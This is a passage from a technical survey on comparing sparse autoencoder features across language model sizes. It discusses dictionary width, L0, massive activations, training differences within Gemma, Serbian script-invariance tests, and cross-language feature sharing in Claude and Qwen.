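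At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE. It needed one feature per first letter on average, while the ordinary SAE spread the same information over three. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train. When the researchers increased the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, almost all of their measures stayed stable or improved for the Matryoshka SAEs but often got worse for the other types.

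These results are a good reason to prefer Gemma Scope 2 over the original Gemma Scope when comparing model sizes. Gemma Scope 2 uses a form of Matryoshka training, so its features should depend less on the choice of width. How much less is uncertain, because it combines Matryoshka training with a different selection rule and a frequency penalty, and McDougall and colleagues list whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve feature splitting as an open problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

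### The same width or the same expansion factor

A researcher can give every model the same number of features, or scale the dictionary with the activation vector. Gemma Scope 2 offers the same widths for all five sizes of Gemma 3, so its expansion factor falls as the vector gets longer. Dividing each width by the vector length gives these factors:

| Gemma 3 model | Vector length | Factor at 16,384 features | Factor at 65,536 | Factor at 262,144 |
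|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 640 | 25.6 | 102.4 | 409.6 |
| 1B | 1,152 | 14.2 | 56.9 | 227.6 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 6.4 | 25.6 | 102.4 |
| 12B | 3,840 | 4.3 | 17.1 | 68.3 |
| 27B | 5,376 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 48.8 |

At a width of 16,384, the smallest model has more than eight times as many features per number in its vector as the largest. This ratio, the expansion factor, also falls with model size in Gemma 2, though less sharply. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives vector lengths of 2,304 for the 2B model and 3,584 for the 9B, so the factor drops from 7.1 to 4.6. *Qwen-Scope* instead keeps the factor at 16 for its dense models, so the width grows with vector length.

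Fixed width could make larger models look more abstract than they are. The argument has three premises:

1. A larger model represents more concepts at a given layer.
2. An SAE with too few features for the number of concepts covers several related concepts with one broad feature.
3. If the width stays the same, the number of features per concept falls as the model grows.

If all three hold, features in the larger model will be broader even if both models represent every concept the same way. The larger model's SAE would also have fewer narrow features to absorb cases from the broad ones, so the broad features would miss fewer of the cases they should cover.

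The third premise follows from the first, and the first is plausible because larger models know more, though counting a model's concepts directly is hard. The second is the weakest. Within a single model, smaller dictionaries have broader features, but the novel features that Leask and colleagues found show that a small dictionary can also leave a concept out. Broad features would raise the large model's average overlap between paraphrases, but a missing concept would lower its score in a test that looks for one feature for a chosen concept.

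A fixed expansion factor could bias the comparison the other way. The Qwen3 8B model's activation vectors have twice as many dimensions as the 1.7B model's, so its dictionary is twice as wide. If the 8B model has less than twice as many concepts at a layer, it gets more features per concept, and splitting would make its features look narrower. If it has more than twice as many, its features would still look broader. Either is possible because, with superposition, the number of dimensions doesn't determine the number of concepts.

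A practical check is to compare the models both at equal dictionary width and at an equal expansion factor. If the larger model's features look more abstract in both comparisons, a simple difference in dictionary size is unlikely to explain the difference in abstraction. If they look more abstract in one and less abstract in the other, the result reflects the dictionaries more than the models.

Gemma Scope 2 allows both designs, at least on the four layers of each model that have extra widths. The 270M model at 16,384 features and the 4B model at 65,536 have the same factor, 25.6. The 1B model at 16,384 has a factor of 14.2, fairly close to the 12B and 27B models at 65,536, which have factors of 17.1 and 12.2. The dense Qwen models can't be used this way because the suite has only one width for each. Karne's results for Gemma 3 27B at different widths, covered in the next section, show directly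 how much width alone changes the overlap.

A third run should match reconstruction error, since two SAEs with the same width or expansion factor may still capture different shares of their models' activations. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. If the SAE for a 27B model leaves out twice as much as the SAE for a 1B model, the part it leaves out could include abstract features. Matching the error usually means using a different width or L0 for each model, so no single run can hold all the settings fixed, and the best-supported conclusions are those that hold in all three runs.

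### L0, depth, site and model version

L0 affects both how many cases a feature misses and how often it fires wrongly. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features at low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. At high L0 they caught more cases but fired wrongly more often. If the large model's SAE has a higher L0, its features will miss fewer paraphrases, and the large model will look more surface-invariant. Its features will also fire wrongly more often, which is one more reason to test on unrelated text.

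Using the same L0 everywhere may not be entirely fair either. The best balance for first letters came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and about 50 to 100 in the second half. If the best L0 changes with depth, it may also change with model size. Gemma Scope 2 has L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150 on its four selected layers, so a researcher can at least check whether the models rank the same at all three.

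Layer numbers don't correspond across model sizes. Layer 9 is about halfway through the 270M version of Gemma 3 but only a quarter of the way through the 4B version. Matching layers by relative depth is a better default, but layers at 50% depth may not do the same processing in both models. If a larger model finishes some piece of processing at 40% of its depth and a smaller one at 60%, comparing them at 50% would show a difference that only reflects where that processing happens.

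Comparing the models' score curves across all layers is safer than comparing only each model's best layer, because a larger model has more layers and so more chances of a high score by luck. Choosing the layer on one set of texts and measuring on another also avoids this problem.

The site within the layer should match as well. An MLP-output SAE is trained only on what one layer's MLP adds. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers and the 2B model has 26, so one MLP may do a smaller share of the work in the larger model. The residual stream avoids that problem, but McDougall and colleagues found that replacing it with its SAE reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more than the same replacement at the other two sites.

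For Gemma 3, the base models' SAEs give a cleaner comparison across sizes than the instruction-tuned models' SAEs. Google DeepMind trained all the base SAEs on text from the same source. For the instruction-tuned models, it continued training the base SAEs on conversations, with prompts from public datasets and responses from the corresponding Gemma models. The SAE for the instruction-tuned 270M model was therefore trained partly on that model's answers, and the SAE for the 27B model partly on much better ones. Differences between their features might come from those answers.

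### Very large activations and reconstruction scores

Matching reconstruction error requires a reliable measure of it, and the usual measure can be badly misleading. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations seem to help attention by giving it a default target. They vary so much more than the other entries that most of a layer's variance can lie along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly.

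Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give a simple formula for the distortion. If $w_1$ is the share of variance along the main direction, the true error on everything else is larger than the reported error by a factor of about

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the main direction}}{\text{reported unexplained share}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

When 97% of the variance lies in the main direction, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 33 times the reported fraction. Their own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B were the most extreme case, explaining 99.96% of the total variance but leaving 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

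The size of the effect differs between models in one family. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan used, the main direction held 78% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B and 70% in Gemma 2 9B, so excluding it multiplies the unexplained share by about 4.6 and 3.3. If an SAE for each model reported 5% of the variance as unexplained, the two would seem to match, but their error on the remaining variance, which is what matters for abstraction, would be about 23% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger. The main direction's share can also change with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93% to 94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer.

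For published SAEs, the distortion depends heavily on how the developers prepared the activations. The typical ratio between the two errors was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and only 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For Qwen-Scope, it was 98.8 on unfiltered activations. The Qwen Team had removed extremely large activations before training but didn't publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried three cutoffs, each removing about 0.8% of activations, and the ratio dropped to about 1.03. Comparing errors between Qwen models therefore requires filtering the activations first, and comparisons using Gemma Scope 2 should report the error outside the main direction.

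Massive activations also affect which features a researcher picks. Researchers often rank features by how much the model's predictions worsen when each one is switched off. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, 47 of the top 50 features in this ranking had no close match in a second SAE that differed only in its random seed. Each run had split the main direction across many features in a different way. Differences between the top 50 features of two model sizes could therefore come from chance in training rather than from size. Delisle and Tan's Gemma 2 SAEs did not have this problem, with 87% to 92% of the top features recurring. In models that do have it, leaving out the features that point partly along the main direction (at most 4% of features) mostly fixes the ranking.

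Even without massive activations, SAEs differ between runs. Delisle and Tan found that only 44% to 68% of features in the whole dictionary had a match in another run on the same model. To count as an effect of model size, a difference between a 4B and a 12B model therefore needs to be bigger than the difference between two SAEs trained on the 4B model.

### Training differences inside the Gemma families

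A researcher can adjust the SAEs but not how the language models were trained, and models in the same family differ in more than size. The amount of training text also varies, and larger models don't always get more. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model, 4 trillion for the 4B, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B. Google's model card *gemma 3 270m* gives 6 trillion for the 270M model, more than the 1B and 4B models received. That is about 22,000 tokens per parameter for the 270M model, 2,000 for the 1B and 500 for the 27B.

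If seeing more text makes features more abstract, the 270M model has an advantage over the 1B model that is unrelated to size. Between 1B and 27B, model size and the amount of training text rise together, so their effects can't be separated. Gemma 2 has the same problem, since its 2B, 9B and 27B models were trained on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*.

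The languages may differ too, but the evidence conflicts. The 270M model card describes one training dataset for all five sizes, with content in more than 140 languages. A page of personal notes titled *Gemma 3*, which is a weak source, lists the 1B model as English only. Both could be true if Google trained the 1B model on many languages but supports only English.

The uncertainty matters most for tests of sharing between languages. Suppose a feature fires on both English and Korean sentences in the 27B model but only on English ones in the 1B model. This might be because the 1B model is poor at Korean. Checking how well each model predicts ordinary Korean text would help rule this out. A later section covers the effect of the language mix in training.

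The models also differ in whether they accept images. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) notes that all four sizes from 1B to 27B do except the 1B, and the training tokens for Gemma 3 include images. A concept that appears in both images and text might get a more general representation than one that appears only in text, so a jump in abstraction between the 1B and 4B models could come from the images.

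Finally, the smaller models may have been trained by distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher model assigns to the next token. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on that family, describes training the 2B and 9B models this way, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes a similar recipe for Gemma 3. A distilled model might also pick up some of its teacher's general representations, although matching outputs doesn't require matching internals. If it does pick them up, a comparison within Gemma would underestimate the effect of size, and finding no difference between Gemma 2 2B and 27B would be weak evidence about models trained independently.

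### A comparison that changes everything at once: GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B

The LessWrong post *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* shows how these problems affect an actual result. It compares GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma 2 9B, which is about 70 times larger. The author wrote 688 short texts in seven categories. Most come in sets of three that express the same idea in different forms, such as a formula, the formula in words, and ordinary prose. The author then used published residual-stream SAEs to find which features fired on each text.

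Counting from zero, the author used layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 of 12 in GPT-2 and layers 23, 30, 37 and 41 of 42 in Gemma, so the relative depths match quite well. But the models come from different developers and were released five years apart, so their training differs in many ways, as well as their size. The dictionaries can't match in both width and expansion factor, because GPT-2's vector has 768 numbers and Gemma's has 3,584.

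Among the 20 most active features, the overlap between different forms of text was 60.3% in Gemma and 18.9% in GPT-2, which seems to favor the larger model. But a text activated about 7% to 38% of Gemma's features and only about 1% of GPT-2's. When a text activates so many features, many of the strongest ones may fire on almost everything. The post attributes the higher overlap to denser activation, and the summary gives no random-pair baseline for this measure.

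The author does give a baseline for another measure, the cosine similarity between the full lists of feature activations. In Gemma, texts on the same topic had a similarity of 0.825 and texts on different topics 0.695, a difference of 0.13. In GPT-2, the values were 0.503 and 0.137, a difference of 0.37. By this measure, the smaller model separates topics more clearly. The author argues that Gemma's small difference is an artifact of its dense activations, and points to two other measures on which Gemma's texts cluster more strongly by topic. That may be right, but testing it would require SAEs with similar L0.

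The author also looked at what the post calls specialist features, which respond selectively to one category of text. Their average Jaccard overlap between forms of the same topic was 0.151 in GPT-2 and 0.181 in Gemma, so in both models these features depended mostly on how the text was written. The overlap barely changed with a 70-fold increase in parameters, which is some evidence against a large effect of size. But a difference between the dictionaries could have hidden a real gain in abstraction, and we can't tell with only one SAE recipe per model.

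## The same sentences in four written forms, tested on three sizes of Gemma 3

Karne's study changes far fewer things at once than the comparison of GPT-2 Small with Gemma 2 9B. All of the main tests use Gemma 3 models and one suite of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2. The SAEs have 16,384 features and an L0 between 10 and 20, and they cover the residual stream at every layer. Karne mainly tests whether automatic labels still hold when a text changes language or script, and most of the results are for the 27B model. But Karne repeated the tests on the 1B and 12B models, which makes this the closest study so far to a controlled comparison of sizes.

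### Why Serbian

Most ways of changing how a text looks, such as translating or paraphrasing it, also change its meaning a little. Serbian text can change script without changing meaning, because Serbs write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed table converts one into the other without loss. The word for "bridge", for example, is "most" in Latin letters and "мост" in Cyrillic. If a feature fires on a sentence in one script but not in the other, the cause can't be language, wording or meaning.

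The tokenizer splits the Cyrillic and Latin versions differently, so a language model receives quite different inputs for each. The average test sentence takes 45 tokens in Serbian Cyrillic, 39.5 in Serbian Latin and 26 in English. The difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, so it probably did not drive the results.

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated sentences. About 100 each came from news, educational and travel texts. FLORES+ supplied the English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions, and Karne used the fixed table to produce the Serbian Latin version. In all four forms, each sentence has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts.

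Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them, and two native speakers per language checked the results. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian translations and 71% of the Serbian translations, and corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words. Of the 88 Serbian corrections, 74 fixed an error in meaning. Without this check, some of the Serbian failures reported below might have been translation errors.

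### Overlap in the 27B model

Karne compared pairs of texts that differ in one respect or in several, and averaged the Jaccard overlap of their sets of active features over all layers of Gemma 3 27B.

| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | a sentence in Serbian Cyrillic and in Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | an English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 |
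| Language | a sentence in Serbian Cyrillic and in Russian | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning | an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

For two texts that activate 22 features each, an overlap of 0.73 means they share about 19 features, 0.39 means about 12, and 0.13 means about 5. So a little over half of the active features stay the same when script, language and wording all change. About seven of these shared features reflect the content rather than what any two sentences have in common.

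The overlap for meaning alone peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines. The overlap between the two scripts stays high for most of the model and drops sharply near the end. This drop is roughly what one would expect, since the last layers prepare the next token, which differs between scripts, though Karne makes no strong claim about it.

Two design details probably make the scripts look somewhat more alike than they are. First, the baseline for the script comparison is an unrelated Russian sentence, which shares only the alphabet with the Serbian Cyrillic one. Any features for Serbian as a language therefore count towards the 0.73, although two unrelated Serbian sentences would also share them. Second, the active set comes from the final token, which in most of these sentences is a full stop in both scripts. A feature for Cyrillic letters is less likely to fire on a full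 stop than on a Cyrillic word.

The order of the four comparisons stayed the same when Karne used a higher L0. With 262,144 features instead of 16,384, all the overlaps fell by a similar amount, but their order and how they varied across layers barely changed. Karne attributes the fall to sparser activation in the wider dictionary. Feature splitting would also cause it, because a sentence and its paraphrase are more likely to activate different features when the features are narrower.

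That fall in overlap matters for comparing sizes, because 16,384 features give the 27B model a much smaller expansion factor than the 1B model. If a wider dictionary lowers the overlap in every model, matching the 1B model's expansion factor would reduce the 27B model's overlap and any lead it has. But Karne tried a wider dictionary only on the 27B model, and used 262,144 features, far more than needed to match the 1B model's expansion factor.

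For Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs, changing only the script left an overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.73 for Gemma 3. The four comparisons followed much the same pattern in both. Because the model family, training recipe and dictionary width all differ, the lower overlap can't be used to judge the effect of model size, but it shows how large a difference those other factors can make.

Karne claims that the same pattern holds in the 1B, 12B and 27B models, but does not claim that overlap grows with size. In all three, changing the script changes the active set less than changing the language does, the overlap for meaning alone stays well above its baseline, and the overlap between paraphrases is roughly constant across layers. The 1B curves are noisier, and the study gives no average overlaps for the 1B or 12B model.

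### Overlap at five sizes in an earlier study

An earlier study, Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), does give an average for each size. It tested all five Gemma 3 models, from 270M to 27B, using SAEs with 65,536 features and a medium L0 on three or four layers per model. Its dataset is much smaller, with only 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and the two Serbian scripts. Google Translate produced the Serbian, and a language model, rather than native speakers, checked it.

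The overlap between the same sentence in the two scripts rose with each increase in model size, from 0.50 in the 270M model to 0.65 in the 27B. The overlap between unrelated sentences in the two scripts fell from 0.42 to 0.21. Karne concludes that script invariance strengthens with scale. The table shows how much more related sentences overlap than unrelated ones, calculated from the study's averages.

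| Sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence in the two Serbian scripts | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Original in one Serbian script, paraphrase in the other | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Original and paraphrase, both in Serbian Latin | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Original and paraphrase, both in Serbian Cyrillic | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
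| Original and paraphrase, both in English | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The Serbian rows all rise with model size and catch up with the English row, which stays flat over a hundredfold increase in parameters. If larger models had more surface-invariant features in general, the English row should rise too. The simpler explanation is that the small models handle Serbian poorly, since it makes up only 0.2% to 0.27% of web pages, according to figures Karne cites in the later study. In the 270M model, two unrelated Serbian Latin sentences had an overlap of 0.49, not far below the 0.60 for a sentence and its paraphrase. A model whose features detect that a text is Serbian but capture little of its content would produce similar overlaps.

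Before the baseline is subtracted, the overlap between English paraphrases falls from 0.63 to 0.48 as model size increases. Karne suggests that larger models develop finer features, which separate paraphrases that a small model treats as the same. This is nearly the opposite of becoming more abstract, at least with respect to wording.

In the 270M model, changing the script of a Serbian sentence altered more of its features than rewording it did. The two were about equal in the 1B model, and from 4B upwards changing the script altered fewer. So the features of larger models seem to depend less on script relative to wording, at least for Serbian.

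The amount of training text doesn't fully account for the rise, since the 1B model was trained on less text than the 270M model and still does better on three of the four Serbian rows and about as well on the other. From 1B upwards, we can't separate the effects of size and training text using the averages. With only 30 sentences and no reported margins of error, the small differences between the 12B and 27B models may be noise.

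### Miss rates by model size

To measure the miss rate, Karne took features that fired on a sentence in both English and Russian, and kept only those whose automatic labels from Neuronpedia describe content rather than spelling or a particular language. Karne did not use Serbian to select features, so neither Serbian script had an advantage.

A feature labeled "border" at layer 40 of the 27B model fires on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about a bridge linking Brazil with French Guiana, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. With labels written by Claude Sonnet, the features selected at layer 53 missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases and 30.1% of the Serbian sentences. The labels don't show this difference, and someone who tested the features only in English would consider them reliable.

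Karne reports that at 1B and 12B, too, features miss Serbian more often than English or Russian, and the disadvantage of Cyrillic grows with depth. The study does not compare the three sizes with one another, but its tables allow it. The 27B model has two sets of results, one with labels from Claude Sonnet and one with labels from Gemini Flash Lite, a smaller Google model. The 1B and 12B results use Gemini's labels, so the table below uses the Gemini-labeled results for all three sizes. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The 27B figures for Serbian have no interval because they are simple averages of the two scripts' miss rates.

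| Relative depth (layers in 1B, 12B, 27B) | Serbian, 1B | Serbian, 12B | Serbian, 27B | English paraphrase, 1B / 12B / 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 25% (7, 12, 16) | 13.8% (8.3–27.3) | 23.2% (17.5–30.0) | 19.5% | 9.0% / 15.5% / 13.6% |
| about 50% (13, 24, 31) | 35.6% (31.3–40.2) | 20.4% (16.1–28.1) | 21.8% | 15.2% / 11.7% / 9.5% |
| about 65% (17, 31, 40) | 36.8% (25.1–52.0) | 26.0% (23.0–29.2) | 22.3% | 7.1% / 8.5% / 8.3% |
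| about 85% (22, 41, 53) | 53.8% (42.8–67.3) | 32.6% (30.0–36.1) | 26.3% | 5.9% / 10.0% / 7.9% |

The miss rates don't consistently support the idea that larger models have more surface-invariant features. For Serbian, the miss rate at about 85% depth halves between the 1B and the 27B model, but at about 25% depth the 1B model has the lowest rate. English also shows no consistent advantage for larger models, and the 1B model has the lowest rate at about 85% depth.

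The confidence intervals support only part of this. At 50% and 85% depth, the intervals for the 1B and 12B models don't overlap, so the difference between them probably doesn't come from the choice of features. At 25% and 65% they overlap, and the 1B model's good result at 25% could easily be due to chance, since its interval includes the values for both larger models. The 12B and 27B models are closer. At 85% depth, the Latin miss rate is 27.9% in the 12B model and 22.3% in the 27B, and the Cyrillic rates are 37.3% and 30.3%. The intervals overlap slightly in both cases. With Claude Sonnet's labels, the 27B average would be 30.1% instead of 26.3%, removing more than half of its lead over the 12B model.

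The labels can change the result this much because they determine which features are tested. Each model also has its own pool of features, and requiring them to fire in both English and Russian probably makes the smaller models look better, so the selection is unlikely to explain the 1B model's high miss rate in later layers.

The low miss rate at 25% depth is weaker evidence of abstraction, because features that fire on almost anything rarely miss. Karne checked this for the 27B model with unrelated sentences, and the selected features at layer 16 fired on about 19% of them. The study doesn't report this check for the other two sizes. The earlier study found more overlap between unrelated sentences in the smaller models, so the 1B model's early features may be less selective rather than more abstract.

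Keeping 16,384 features at every size could also have given the 27B model broader features, which miss less. But broader features should miss fewer English paraphrases too, and the 27B model's don't, at least compared with the 1B model's at 65% and 85% depth. Karne's test with a wider dictionary measured only overlap, so nobody has yet checked whether the miss rates change with width.

### The gap between the two scripts

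At 85% depth, features miss Serbian Cyrillic 1.18 times as often as Serbian Latin in the 1B model, 1.33 times as often in the 12B and 1.36 times as often in the 27B. Taken at face value, this increase means that larger models are more sensitive to script. If they represented meaning more independently of script, the two miss rates should converge as models grow.

The rise in the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin miss rates does not establish that the gap between scripts widens with model size. The 1B model's interval, 1.00 to 1.42, includes the ratios for the other two models. The ratio also rises partly because its denominator, the Latin miss rate, falls. In percentage points, the gap is almost constant, at 8.8 in the 1B model, 9.4 in the 12B and 8.0 in the 27B. The right feature fires more often in the 27B model than in the 1B model in both scripts, but the 27B model still does worse in Cyrillic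 than in Latin.

Karne attributes the gap to exposure. The order of the miss rates, from English through Russian and Serbian Latin to Serbian Cyrillic, follows the estimated amount of text in each form on the web. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of web pages, and Russian of 6% to 7%. Serbia's internet registry estimates that Latin script accounts for about 70% of Serbian usage, whereas the earlier study had assumed that Serbs use the two scripts about equally.

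Exposure could also explain the effect of size. The 27B model was trained on far more text than the 1B model, possibly with a different mix of languages, so it was probably trained on more Serbian. If the 1B model's training data had included almost no Serbian, its 54% miss rate would mostly reflect how little of the language it had learned. It must have learned some, since in the earlier study it separated related from unrelated Serbian sentences better than the 270M model did in most comparisons. Neither study measured how well each model predicts ordinary Serbian text, so we can't compare the miss rates at equal skill in Serbian.

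### Romanized text in Llama and Gemma 2

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the high overlap between the Serbian scripts. The researchers converted sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese to Latin letters, then compared the features associated with each language in its native and romanized forms. The overlap was typically below 0.3, and the romanized text shared almost no features with English either.

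The contradiction mostly disappears once we look at how they chose the features. For each feature, they estimated how often it fires in each language and computed the entropy of that distribution:

$$H_i = -\sum_{l} p_{i,l} \log p_{i,l}$$

Here $p_{i,l}$ is the share of feature $i$'s firing that falls in language $l$. A feature that fires only in Hindi has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally in ten languages has an entropy of about 2.3. Verma and colleagues kept only the features with low entropy. This removes a feature that fires for bridges in every language but keeps one for the letters of Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The result therefore shows that language-specific features are tied to script, which is not very surprising, but leaves open whether features for concepts are also tied to script.

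Karne offers a different explanation, that romanized Hindi or Chinese is largely an artificial form that a model rarely encounters, whereas Serbs use both of their scripts. Both explanations could be right. The studies also recorded different activations, since Verma and colleagues used SAEs on the MLP layers instead of the residual stream.

Word order mattered much less than script. When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within sentences, the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. The features that mark a language therefore seem to depend on which words and characters appear, and very little on grammar.

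Verma and colleagues did most of their work on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The larger models were much better at translating romanized text, but the overlap between native and romanized text stayed low. They conclude that limited capacity does not explain the separation. This fits the constant gap between the Serbian scripts, because a larger model can understand a text better and still keep separate features for how it is written.

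### Adding an adjective, at all five sizes

The flat English results are the most surprising part of the Gemma evidence, and they come from only one kind of test, paraphrasing. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) ran a different test in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, on all five sizes of Gemma 3, using sparse autoencoders with 16,384 and 262,144 features. They recorded which features fired on the noun in a short sentence such as "This is a shovel", then added up to five adjectives, one at a time, and counted how many of those features stopped firing on the noun. A feature for shovels should still fire when the shovel is described as yellow.

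Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's features stopped firing. With one adjective, the loss grew with depth and levelled off at about 50% in the later layers. Five adjectives raised it by roughly another 20 percentage points. Bolik and colleagues describe the trends as broadly consistent from 270M to 27B and claim no improvement with size. If features for ordinary objects were more stable in larger models, the loss should have been smaller in those models.

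The test is harsh, though, because a feature counts as lost as soon as its score falls below the threshold. In the Gemma models, about half or more of the features lost in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the same noun. Most of these scored near zero rather than strongly negative when they disappeared, so the model's representation may have changed less than the count suggests. Feature absorption could explain some losses, for example if a narrower feature replaced the "shovel" feature. But it is probably not the main cause, because Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in SAEs without Matryoshka training, which should be more prone to absorption.

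They also measured whether words from one human category, such as "hawk" and "penguin" for birds, activate similar features, which is closer to generality. They grouped the words by how much their sets of active features overlapped, then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For SAEs with 16,384 features and the low L0 that Karne used, the best scores at any layer, from the smallest model to the largest, were 0.40, 0.42, 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39. With a high L0, they were 0.42, 0.46, 0.47, 0.46 and 0.44.

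Neither series rises steadily, although taking the best layer should favor the larger models. Grouping the words by the similarity of their activation vectors, without an SAE, gave 0.47 for the 270M model and 0.40 for the 27B. So the SAEs are probably not masking an improvement in the larger models, at least for everyday English nouns.

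## Sharing between languages in Claude, Qwen and other models

In Karne's Gemma 3 tests, larger models had more overlap between the two Serbian scripts but no more overlap between English paraphrases. The idea that larger models share more between languages predates those tests, and Anthropic made it widely known. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. Anthropic takes this as evidence that Claude uses an abstract space of meanings whichever language it is reading or writing.

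### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

The experiment behind that figure comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. The researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each text. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they computed the Jaccard overlap between the two versions' features, using unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as the baseline.

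The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE. An SAE reconstructs its input activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from that MLP's input. In the cross-layer version, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features in total.

Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, and those in the middle layers were shared much more. Haiku's overlap was higher than the smaller model's, and the gain was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. English and French share an alphabet and many words, so a feature for a string of letters can fire on both versions of a paragraph. Such a feature rarely fires on the Chinese version, so overlap with Chinese is more likely to reflect meaning.

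The comparison used the same kind of text for both models, a baseline matched to the language pair, and every layer instead of one favorable layer. But the description of the test identifies the other network only as "the smaller model" and omits its size, its training data and the number of features in its dictionary. Karne found that a wider dictionary lowered every overlap in Gemma 3 27B, so a difference in dictionary width could create or hide part of the gap between the models.

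Counting features that fire anywhere in a paragraph can also inflate the overlap. When Karne applied this rule to single sentences, the overlap was close to 1.0 for every pair. Expressing the gain as a ratio can therefore mislead. Suppose translations overlap by 0.10 in a small model and 0.22 in a large one, while unrelated paragraphs overlap by 0.04 and 0.16. The overlap between translations has more than doubled, but the part due to meaning is 0.06 in both models. Lindsey and colleagues measured the baseline for unrelated paragraphs, so they could rule this out, but it is unclear from Anthropic's summary whether "more than twice" is before or after subtracting it.

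Interventions give stronger evidence that the shared features in Haiku have the same function in each language. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 fired on all three prompts. They then suppressed the features for "antonym" and switched on features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and Haiku answered with a synonym in the language of the question. The intervention needed six times the normal activation, but it started to work at about four times in all three languages. English still had an advantage, because the multilingual features for "large" often promoted the English word more strongly than its equivalents. Lindsey and colleagues describe these interventions only for Haiku, so the results don't show that a smaller model's features are shared less.

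### Toxicity in thirteen languages

Instead of averaging over whole paragraphs, a test in *Qwen-Scope* follows one concept, toxicity, through 13 languages in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The languages range from English and German to Tatar and Amharic. For each language, the Qwen Team used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts to score every feature $f$ at every layer:

$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

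A feature that fires at least once in 80% of toxic texts and 10% of clean ones scores 0.7. The team scored features separately for each language and compared the ten highest-scoring features from each. These lists overlapped most for closely related languages, particularly European ones, and in the middle layers. The larger model had "somewhat stronger and more stable overlap overall".

Jaccard overlap is a coarse measure for lists of ten features. Two languages that share four features have an overlap of 4/16, or 0.25, and two that share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. A modest difference between the models could therefore reflect about one shared feature per pair of languages.

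In the second, stricter test, the team applied the features it had found in English directly to the other languages, marking a text as toxic if any of these features fired on any token. The score was F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that get flagged. In English, the best F1 was above 0.90 in both models. The English features also worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Transfer was better and more stable in the 8B model.

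Half of the 1,000 test texts in each language were toxic, so a rule that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.70 in a distant language would therefore mean almost no transfer.

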